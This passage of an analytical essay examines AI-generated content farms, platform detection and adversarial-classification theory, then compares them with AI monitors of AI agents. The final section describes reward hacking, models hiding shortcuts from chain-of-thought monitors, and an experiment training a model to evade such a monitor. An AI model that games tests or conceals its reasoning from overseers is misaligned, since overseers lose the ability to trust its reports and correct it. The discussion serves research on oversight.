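Kapwing estimated that the 278 channels earned $117 million a year. It used the midpoints of ranges from Social Blade, a site that estimates income from views. The most viewed channel, Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per 1,000 views. At that rate, the Filipino student Garilao would have earned about $1 million from his nearly 500 million views, yet he reported only $9,000 in his best month. Advertising rates vary between countries, but the comparison suggests that Kapwing's estimate could be several times too high. The estimate also includes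 channels whether or not YouTube was paying them.

In January 2026, Kapwing rechecked the 100 most-subscribed slop channels. It found that 11 had disappeared and five had no videos left, according to Net Influencer. Roth reports in *YouTube’s top AI slop channels are disappearing* that YouTube said it had removed 11 of the channels Kapwing flagged and suspended one from its payment scheme. The owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest, though news reports often credited YouTube with removing all 16. A renamed channel may still be posting.

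Some of these losses may be ordinary turnover. In the TikTok study described earlier, 18% of the accounts became inaccessible in about three months, slightly more than the 16% that Kapwing found over a similar period. The 16 channels had only about 7% of the views that Kapwing counted across all 278. Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* reported that Bandar Apna Dost still had over 400 videos online, and Tubefilter reported that slop remained common on the platform.

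### What a new account sees

Kapwing also tried to measure exposure by opening a new account on each of two platforms and classifying the first 500 videos it saw. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes the second test.

| | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Videos counted | 104 of 500 (21%) | 294 of 500 (59%) |
| What counted | AI-generated videos | Videos with obvious AI visuals, and cheap compilations with AI scripts and voices |

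Kapwing concluded that TikTok showed new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but its tests took place seven months apart, while video generators were improving, and used different definitions. Kapwing described the 104 YouTube videos only as AI-generated in its first report, but its second called them "AI brainrot", a term for nonsensical videos that viewers find hard to stop watching. A heading in the TikTok report also gives the share of slop as one in three, which contradicts the report's own count.

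Each result comes from a single feed. A platform has almost no data on a new user, so it starts with popular videos and adjusts to what the person watches. Kapwing does not report how long its staff watched each video. If they paused on the AI videos to classify them, TikTok may have counted the extra viewing time as interest and shown more AI videos.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested TikTok's feed with accounts they controlled. The feed responded to explicit signals, such as marking a video "Not Interested", and to implicit ones. When the accounts stopped signalling a lack of interest in a topic, it took over many of their feeds again. An established user may therefore see much more or much less slop than a new one, depending on their past behaviour and how persistently they reject it.

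Kapwing's staff classified 10,742 videos from TikTok's pages for popular tags. They counted as slop 57% of the children's videos, about a third of those on science, health and history, and less than 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that this kind of manual classification is subjective and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject. The tests are good evidence that a new user can quickly come across a lot of AI video, but they can't show its share of all viewing.

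### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Supply and exposure are easier to compare in music, because the French streaming service Deezer publishes figures for both. These figures cover only fully AI-generated songs. The 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) and from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The 2026 figures come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

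| | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer says listening to AI tracks is low because it keeps all the ones it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. This probably helps, but comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of streams exaggerates the effect. The upload figures cover only new tracks, while people also listen to decades of older music, so new AI tracks would have a fairly small share of streams even without the defence. A fairer test would compare streams of AI and human tracks released in the same month.

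Exposure to AI content is also growing. Between November 2025 and June 2026, its share of streams at least doubled, while its share of uploads rose by about half.

Many of these streams come from bots. Farms can use bots to play their own tracks and claim a larger share of the royalty pool, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the 85% figure still applies, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

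AI tracks nevertheless seem to account for only a small part of streaming fraud. If they had 0.5% of streams in 2025 and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams made up about 0.4% of all streams, or one twentieth of the fraud Deezer found. Even at 3% of streams, the top of the 2026 range, AI tracks would account for about a third of the fraud. A ban on AI music would therefore leave most of the fraud in place.

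Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, but farms still earn money from bot streams it doesn't detect.

### How far to trust Deezer's detector

All these figures depend on Deezer's AI detector, which looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer says the detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At those rates, on a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. The detector is far more accurate than the video classifier in S-CTS, partly because "fully AI-generated" is a much clearer category than slop.

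As with other classifiers, the miss rate is the less certain of the two error rates. The detector works best on generators that Deezer has examples from, such as Suno and Udio, though Deezer reports progress in recognising unfamiliar ones. If a farm used a generator that the detector couldn't recognise, Deezer would count the farm's tracks as human and understate the AI share of both uploads and streams. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem and to its own success.

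Deezer has published one figure about exposure on other services. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Even a very small share of AI music could produce the 57% figure. If everyone had 1,000 tracks and one track in 1,200 was AI-generated, about 57% of people would have at least one by chance.

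### Deezer's and Spotify's removals

Deezer kept over 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It had detected 13.4 million of them in 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026. At 90,000 AI uploads a day, only about 22 million could have arrived in that time. Deezer may have counted the two totals differently, or it may have found millions of older tracks it had previously missed, in which case part of the increase reflects better detection rather than more uploads.

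In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months. Deleting the unplayed tracks could add millions of removals without changing what anyone hears.

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, or about 205,000 a day. Deezer was receiving only about 110,000 new tracks a day in April 2025, including both human and AI music. Music distributors usually send the same releases to both services, so Spotify's total probably includes many older tracks or uploads blocked before release. Spotify did not say how many of the 75 million were AI-generated, what share of all spam it had caught or how often people had played the tracks, so the total does not show whether listeners were hearing less spam.

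### Measuring what people see

The best method for measuring exposure across platforms comes from a study of false and misleading posts rather than slop. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, a group of fact-checking organisations collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. From each of six platforms, they drew a random sample of 500 posts per country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. This made the sample approximate what people saw rather than what had been uploaded.

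Professional fact-checkers judged about 25% of the sampled TikTok posts and 12% of the YouTube posts to be misinformation, up from about 20% and 8.5% in the spring. AI generated 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, so AI-generated misinformation made up about 6% of the TikTok sample and 2% of the YouTube sample. The YouTube figure is based on only about 45 posts.

The shares among all posts on these platforms would be lower, because the researchers searched for posts on five subjects that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine. About half of their search terms were ambiguous or typical of false claims. This round of the study was the first to measure AI-generated posts, so it can't show whether they were becoming more common.

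Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. In the TikTok study, about 45% of AI content did, though the two samples differ.

Science Feedback also looked for signs that platforms were paying accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. On YouTube, 81% of these channels that were eligible for payment seemed to be earning money, compared with 90% of eligible credible channels. On Facebook, the shares were 22% and 51%. In late 2025, a record of spreading misinformation apparently did little to stop a YouTube channel from earning. However, many of these accounts were probably not content farms, and YouTube has since rewritten its payment rules.

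The researchers could only estimate this, because no platform gave them payment records and four of the six platforms offered no way to tell from outside. They asked all six for a random sample of public posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave them access to search tools for programmers. For Facebook, Instagram and X, they had to rely on the sites' own search functions and outside tools.

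### Fake local news in the summer of 2026

Journalists have found many farms that platforms had missed or left alone. Indicator identified 24 YouTube channels that mostly posted AI-made courtroom and police videos and together had over 1.7 billion views. The network of war channels that DFRLab documented had reached a similar number of views.

In the summer of 2026, a wave of AI-generated "news" channels on YouTube claimed that the economies of Democratic-run states were collapsing. One channel, New York Reports, got about 300,000 views for a video about the bank Wells Fargo leaving for Florida, according to The Next Web. Others falsely claimed that Target had closed all its New York shops. YouTube removed several of the channels for spam after the news site Semafor flagged them. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) also describes action in September against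 accounts that Semafor had named earlier that week.

YouTube could evidently act within days once someone pointed out a channel. Its own systems had either failed to find these channels or not classified them as violations. But a channel that YouTube removes on its first day never becomes a news story, so news stories can't show what share of the farms YouTube catches.

The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had worked with YouTube to remove more than 700 accounts since January. The office used a YouTube system that flags videos showing a person's face without permission. A little over 100 of the accounts reportedly carried false claims about Newsom and California, so the total is a better measure of the misuse of Newsom's face than of fake local news. The system would miss a false story about shop closures that showed no protected face.

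LinkedIn has added a "slop" button, which could give it many more reports than journalists and politicians can supply. But reports could rise because users see more slop or because more of them discover the button. LinkedIn could tell the difference by asking a random sample of users to rate posts from their feeds.

### Which defences are holding?

Platforms are not limiting the supply of AI-generated content. Deezer's daily intake of AI tracks grew ninefold in 17 months, and TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. Deezer reported 90,000 tracks a day in both June and October 2026, which may mean that growth had paused or that the company had not updated its figure.

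Deezer's defences seem to be limiting the exposure and income of AI-generated music, though its share of listening is rising. These defences rely on an accurate detector and a willingness not to recommend any fully AI-generated songs. YouTube and TikTok would find this policy harder to copy because they would first have to decide which AI videos count as slop. Farms on both platforms still reach large audiences, but public evidence isn't enough to tell whether their share of viewing is rising or falling.

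Income is the hardest of the four to measure from outside. Only the platforms know which channels they paid and how much, and farms that sell products elsewhere may earn money that even the platforms can't see. YouTube could answer much of the question by publishing two figures each quarter: the share of a random sample of views that went to slop, with its definition of slop, and the amount it had paid to channels it later removed as farms.

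## Does the contest settle down when both sides keep adapting?

A defence that works this year may fail next year, once farms adapt to it. But a contest that never ends can still be stable in one of three senses. In the strictest sense, the platform has a fixed classifier that no farm ever beats. In a weaker sense, farms keep beating the classifier, but the platform retrains it often enough to keep its error rate within limits. In a third sense, the amount of abuse that reaches users stays tolerable, even if individual classifiers fail.

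A platform can keep abuse tolerable without an unbeatable classifier. Suppose farms would get 5% of all views if the platform did nothing. For three months after each retraining, the classifier blocks 90% of those views. Farms then find a way round it, and it blocks only half for a month, until the platform retrains it. Farms beat this classifier three times a year for ever, but they never get more than about 2.5% of views, and they average about 1%. Similarly, email providers' spam filters would soon fail without retraining, yet most people see little spam.

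A steady error rate doesn't guarantee tolerable abuse, however, because the number of missed videos still grows if farms upload more.

### A filter that anticipates the spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains points for sorting emails correctly and loses them for mistakes, above all for blocking legitimate email. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through but loses points for every change made to disguise it, such as one point for each added word. Disguising an email that needs more than 20 extra words therefore loses the spammer more points than it gains.

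The researchers began with an ordinary filter that counts words, like Graham's, and modeled a spammer who makes the easiest changes that will get an email past it. They then built a filter that anticipates those changes. For each email that looks legitimate, it works out which spam emails the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. A few innocent-looking words can therefore count against an email if the spammer is likely to have added them.

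They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails:

| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swapped words for synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved | Swapped words for synonyms | 164 | 1 |

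Added words got every spam email past the ordinary filter, but the improved filter did as well as if the spammer had done nothing. It also blocked fewer legitimate emails. A spammer would rarely send undisguised spam, so an email that looks like it is more likely to be an odd but legitimate one.

These results depend on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and rewards. They also assume that the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works, but not that an improved one has replaced it. A platform has to guess which changes a farm can make easily, and will sometimes guess wrong. Dalvi and colleagues thought full knowledge unlikely in practice, but expected that each side could make a rough estimate.

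### Going round in circles

When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game in which the spammer could add words to messages never settled. The filter's score alternated between two values. In one round, the spammer added the most innocent words available. The filter learned to associate those words with spam, so the spammer stopped using them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

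The improved filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, so its performance stayed within limits as the tactics kept changing. But the researchers used a simplified spammer who always treated the filter as an ordinary one, and a cleverer spammer might have done better.

The same cycle appears in a much smaller game in which a farm can use synthetic voice A or B, and the platform's classifier can detect only one at a time.

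| | Platform detects A | Platform detects B |
|---|---|---|
| Farm uses A | Platform blocks the video | Video gets through |
| Farm uses B | Video gets through | Platform blocks the video |

Each side always chooses its best response, the option that serves it best given what the other side is doing now. If the platform detects A, the farm switches to B. The platform then retrains its classifier to detect B, so the farm goes back to A and the cycle repeats.

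This game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. To reach it, each side has to choose between voices A and B at random, with equal probability. Half of the farm's videos then get through whichever voice it uses, and the platform can't block more than half whichever voice it detects. But two sides that always respond to each other's last move will never reach this equilibrium.

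While the two sides cycle, the faster one does better. If the platform takes P days to detect a new voice and the farm takes F days to notice and switch, the farm's videos get through P/(P + F) of the time. If the platform takes 20 days and the farm takes five, that is 80%. If the platform also took five days, it would be 50%, the same as in the random equilibrium. Shortening the synthetic gap therefore helps most if farms are slow to learn what has changed.

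### Choosing a threshold at random

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied a game in which, as in real life, some attacks earn the attacker more than others. The attacker loses a fixed amount if detected, while the defender gains by catching attackers but is penalized for false alarms. In most cases, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed strategies, because an attacker who knows the defender's detection threshold can stay just below it. The defender should instead pick the threshold at random and flag anything that would earn an attacker more than that.

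For example, suppose three kinds of video earn a farm $1, $2 and $3, and each detection costs it $4 in future income. The platform flags nothing half the time, only the $3 videos a quarter of the time, and both the $2 and $3 videos the remaining quarter. It catches none of the $1 videos, 25% of the $2 videos and 50% of the $3 videos. After subtracting expected losses, each kind earns the farm an average of $1, so the farm gains nothing by choosing the $3 videos over the others.

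In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't fit email spam, since a blocked email earns nothing. It fits content farms better, because a video can collect views for months before a platform removes it.

The equilibrium can still involve a lot of abuse. The attacker imitates honest users, and uses each profitable pattern of behaviour in proportion to how often they do. Their formula implies that, for any pattern the defender flags some of the time, the share of cases that come from attackers is

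$$\frac{c_{fa}}{c_{fa}+c_d},$$

where $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_d$ is what a detection costs the attacker, which the model also counts as the defender's gain. If a false alarm costs a quarter as much as a detection is worth, 20% of the cases come from attackers. If the two are equal, half do. The contest has settled in both examples, but a platform that worries more about wrongful removals has to accept more abuse.

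Randomness helps the defender only sometimes. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can learn to copy it. Switching at random between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate, but only on items where the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items and the defender uses each half the time, the attacker's best copy is wrong about 5% of the time.

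Vorobeychik and Li found that switching at random between classifiers was the best defence against targeted attacks. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender usually did better by always using the more accurate classifier. A farm that posts thousands of videos and doesn't mind which survive seems closer to an indiscriminate attacker. A platform would also struggle to justify a random penalty to a creator who lost income from it. It could, however, fairly choose at random which channels to send for human review.

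### When changing tactics isn't worth the cost

Both sides may stop adapting if each further change costs more than it brings in. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, simulated an attacker who disguises harmful items and a defender who then chooses the best classifier. An undisguised item earns the attacker 1 if it gets through. A disguised one earns less, depending on how much the attacker has changed it and on the charge per unit of change. The attacker's average gain per item was:

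| Cost of a false alarm | No disguise | Free disguise | Charge of 0.2 | Charge of 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as a miss | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Twice a miss | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Ten times a miss | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Even the smaller charge removed almost all the benefit of a disguise, so the attacker had little reason to keep changing. Generative AI moves farms closer to the conditions in the "free disguise" column for anything a model can rewrite or redraw.

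In the bottom row, the attacker gains 0.61 without any disguise, because a defender who fears false alarms lets most items through. Neither side would want to change, but few users would find the result tolerable. Kantarcioglu and colleagues used artificial data and considered a limited set of disguises, so the table shows how costs can affect the outcome but doesn't estimate what a real farm would earn.

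### Retraining on data that the classifier has changed

The analysis so far has assumed that each side knows a good deal about the other. In practice, a platform mostly retrains its classifier on recent data, which farms have already altered in response to the last version. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied when this process settles down. Their model covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, including the strategic classification described earlier.

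Let θ stand for the classifier's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the platform uses them. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point is a θ that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

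$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- **ε (sensitivity)** measures how strongly the data respond to the classifier. If the settings change by one unit, the data move by at most ε units.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. With a large β, a small shift in the data can move the best settings a long way.
- **γ (strong convexity)** measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings. A large γ holds the settings in place.

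Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) contains an example with only one setting. If β equals γ, retraining follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

For a content farm, θ could be how varied a channel's videos have to be, relative to some baseline, for the classifier to treat them as typical of a farm. If θ is 0, farms make videos with a variety of 1. For each unit that θ rises, they change the variety by ε. Starting from 0, the classifier's setting changes as follows:

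| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1 | 7.44 |

With ε = 0.5, farms respond to each change by half as much, and θ settles at 2. With ε = −1, farms go back to repetitive videos when the classifier targets varied ones, then return to varied videos when it targets repetition, a cycle like the one with the spammer's innocent words. The theorem's condition depends only on the size of ε, so −1 counts as 1 and just fails it. With ε = 1.2, each change leads to a larger one, and θ grows without limit. A real farm would eventually stop, perhaps because viewers could no longer follow the videos.

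No weaker condition would guarantee that retraining settles in every case, since Perdomo and colleagues found cases in which it fails as soon as ε reaches γ/β. But retraining may still settle for a platform that doesn't meet the condition. The researchers simulated a lender whose applicants could alter three of ten facts about their finances. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. A method that adjusted the classifier only slightly each round also settled for small values of ε, even though none of the values tested was low enough to meet that method's theoretical condition.

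The theorem is also hard to apply to a modern classifier. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of the field, retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Large neural networks usually violate the strong convexity assumption.

### What makes a farm respond strongly?

In the lending simulation, ε depends on what it costs an applicant to change, and cheaper changes mean a larger ε. Changing a fact by d gains the applicant θ·d and costs d²/(2ε), so the applicant does best by choosing d = ε·θ. If the first unit of change costs $1, ε is 0.5. If it costs 50 cents, ε is 1, which is too high to guarantee convergence in the one-setting example.

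A farm's ε therefore depends on what the classifier measures. Scripts, voices and plots are easy to change, so farms will change them a lot when a classifier relies on them. Phones, established accounts and payment details are harder to replace, so a classifier that relies on those is more likely to settle, as the history of email spam suggests.

The farm's income matters too. In the same calculation, halving the benefit of each unit of change halves the farm's response. A cut in payments can therefore make a classifier more stable even if the farm still makes a profit, as in the break-even model.

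If a platform makes a yes-or-no decision, such as removing all of a channel's income once its score passes a cut-off, a tiny change to the classifier could make many farms change their videos at once. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data jump from 1 to 0 when the model's parameter, θ, reaches 0.5. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

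### Slow farms and slow platforms

Slow adaptation by farms, as seen in most of the older accounts in the Chinese article network, can prevent a cycle but not an escalation. Suppose only half of all farms respond in each round. The case with ε = −1 then settles at 0.5 after one round, because the farms that haven't moved yet balance those that have. The case with ε = 1.2 still grows without limit, but more slowly.

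Suppose the platform is slow and always retrains on data that are one round out of date. With ε = 0.5, the classifier still settles at 2 but takes about twice as long. With ε = −1, it goes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so farms have twice as long to exploit each version.

Updating the classifier cautiously can also fail to stabilise it if the data are out of date. Suppose ε is −2, so that full retraining makes θ swing more and more widely (0, 1, −1, 3, −5). If the platform moved its classifier only halfway towards what the latest data suggested, θ would settle at one third. But if those data were one round old, the same half-steps would keep θ swinging indefinitely between about −0.1 and 0.75.

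### Keeping the old data

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to guarantee stability without assuming anything about how people respond. The platform must train its classifiers with a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning that, over time, their average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single classifier chosen with hindsight. It then picks at random from all the classifiers it has trained, and this mixture is stable even if no single classifier is.

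If the loss is strongly convex, a platform can meet the no-regret requirement by retraining on all the data it has collected, not just the latest. In the example where the data jump at 0.5, a classifier that starts at 0 moves to 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, and gradually closes in on 0.5, the best possible setting. The old data keep the classifier from forgetting one tactic while it learns another.

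The guarantee still holds if the data depend on every classifier the platform has used, as they would if some farms responded late. It also extends to several platforms that face the same farms. An earlier result for several platforms required the sum of their squared εβ/γ ratios to be less than 1. Four platforms with a ratio of 0.5 each would not meet that condition, although each would settle on its own.

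But a stable classifier can still be a bad one, so a platform could mistake stability for success. Farina and Perdomo guarantee only that no fixed classifier would have done better on the same data. If every fixed classifier would have missed half of the farms, the mixture may miss half of them too. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an even worse case, in which retraining settles on the setting with the highest loss when each setting is judged on the data it produces. When β equals γ, this happens for any ε between 0.5 and 1.

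### Nine rounds of Go

Researchers have also trained real attackers and defenders against each other. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did this for the board game Go, where programs had long been far better than any human. Earlier research had found that an otherwise weak opponent could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by getting it to form a ring of stones that it then failed to protect.

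KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding examples of the trick to its training. The program learned to beat the original attacker, but researchers kept training new ones:

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so the last result is more impressive than it looks.

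Tseng and colleagues then ran a more systematic contest of nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against, probably because its training data still included games from every round.

The final defender did much worse against an attacker it had never met. The researchers took an early version of the original attacker and trained it against only the final defender, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, although the defender needed only 64 for superhuman play. It still won by attacking a ring of stones, but the ring had a slightly different shape. A human beginner can learn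 to defend against all these variants, but the defender had apparently learned particular shapes rather than the general idea.

Nine rounds of retraining therefore did not produce an unbeatable program, even in a game with fixed rules and a limited number of moves. A platform's task is harder in one respect, because it can mistakenly harm honest users, a risk that Go doesn't have. But the attackers in the study could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of the defender, whereas a farm may wait months for a removal and still not know the reason.

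The training did make some attacks require more compute. The new attacker was less effective when the defender searched further ahead, and it took considerably more compute to train when the defender's search was raised from 256 steps to 1,024. Against a 256-step search, however, it learned to win sooner than the original attacker had against the undefended program.

### A guard model and its sparring partner

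*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar contest to train DuoGuard, a small guard model that checks messages to and from a chatbot for harmful content. A second model, the generator, rewrites labelled examples in several languages to make DuoGuard misjudge them. The researchers add the examples that DuoGuard misjudges to its training data and retrain it from scratch. They also train the generator to produce more examples like these.

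They proved that an idealised version of this contest converges to an equilibrium. The generator tries to maximise

$$\text{the guard model's average loss}-\lambda\times\text{the generator's distance from its original version},$$

while the guard model tries to minimise its loss. The proof works only if λ, the penalty for moving away from the original version, has a suitable value. The penalty has much the same effect as a high cost of change in the model of retraining, since it limits how strongly the generator responds to each new guard model. A real content farm faces no such penalty unless the changes cost it money or viewers.

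DuoGuard outperformed leading guard models by nearly 10% on English tests and ran 4.5 times as fast. This is good evidence that training against an adversary can produce a better classifier. But Deng and colleagues tested it on fixed sets of questions, so their scores can't show how the finished model would fare against someone who kept adapting to it.

That difference can be large. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading AI models as moderators, without retraining them during the test. After twelve rounds of feedback, the models missed an average of 80.3% of rewritten harmful items.

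A platform that tests a retrained classifier only on last month's farms could make the same mistake as someone who judged KataGo by its games against old attackers. To estimate how long the classifier will last, the platform would have to train a new attacker against it and record how much time and money the attacker needs to evade it.

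## What does this imply for AI systems that monitor other AI systems?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent could repair the program, or it could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the agent's work and flags anything that looks like reward hacking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers now commonly use language models as monitors. A monitor may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), or both.

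The comparison with content farms rests on the claim that a model under pressure to score well can learn to satisfy its monitor without doing what the developers wanted the monitor to ensure. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, just as the man behind Britain Today could choose his next post from the view counts alone.

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a hard task include 20 honest solutions and 200 shortcuts that also pass the tests. A monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts, and the developers reward whatever passes both the tests and the monitor. They will reward 20 honest solutions and 20 shortcuts, so half of the attempts they reward are shortcuts of the kind the monitor misses.

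Small advantages compound over training. If each round raises the odds of such a shortcut by 10%, one that starts in 1 in 1,000 attempts will appear in 93% of attempts after 100 rounds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common.

### A farm and a monitored model compared

| | Content farm | Monitored model |
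|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Views and income | Training rewards |
| Number of attempts | Perhaps hundreds of posts per account | Often many thousands in one training run |
| Feedback | Noisy view counts, and removals that can take months | A score for each attempt in training, but usually little afterwards |
| What the defender controls | Reach, payment and accounts | The model's training, its access and whether it runs at all |
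| What the defender can inspect | Uploads and account records | Actions, written reasoning and internal activity |
| Cost of one miss | Usually one more bad video | Anything from a wasted hour to serious harm |

A model in training gets much better feedback than a farm operator does, so it can find a monitor's weaknesses faster. But developers usually stop changing a model's weights once they release it, so the model doesn't learn from shortcuts that get past the monitor. An agent can still adapt within a task if the monitor gives a reason for blocking an action. Repeated feedback of this kind defeated most of the AI moderators in EvoHarmBench.

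The largest difference from the contest between platforms and farms is that the developer controls the monitored model's training. A platform can't hide from a farm which videos survived, but a developer can keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward. The monitored model's behaviour then doesn't respond directly to changes in the monitor. In the retraining model from the previous section, this makes ε zero, which satisfies the condition for stability. Google's SAFE, an AI system that judges AI output, lacks this advantage because Google doesn't control how farms respond to it.

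### A penalty applied to the wrong thing

Google has described a training run in which it lost this separation by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the run, and the details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

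| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---:|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement even though the total number of shortcuts had risen.

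In a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single comparison. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately created the same problem. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. They picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of that version's shortcuts.

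The researchers then retrained the model to make its reasoning easier to monitor. One variant of their method raised recall to 54.5%, with a false positive rate of 20.1%. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were shortcuts, the monitor would catch about 55 and wrongly flag 181 others, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. More encouragingly, the full method raised the share of genuinely correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%. Platforms can't change content farms' behaviour in this way, because they can improve their own classifiers but can't retrain the farms' models.

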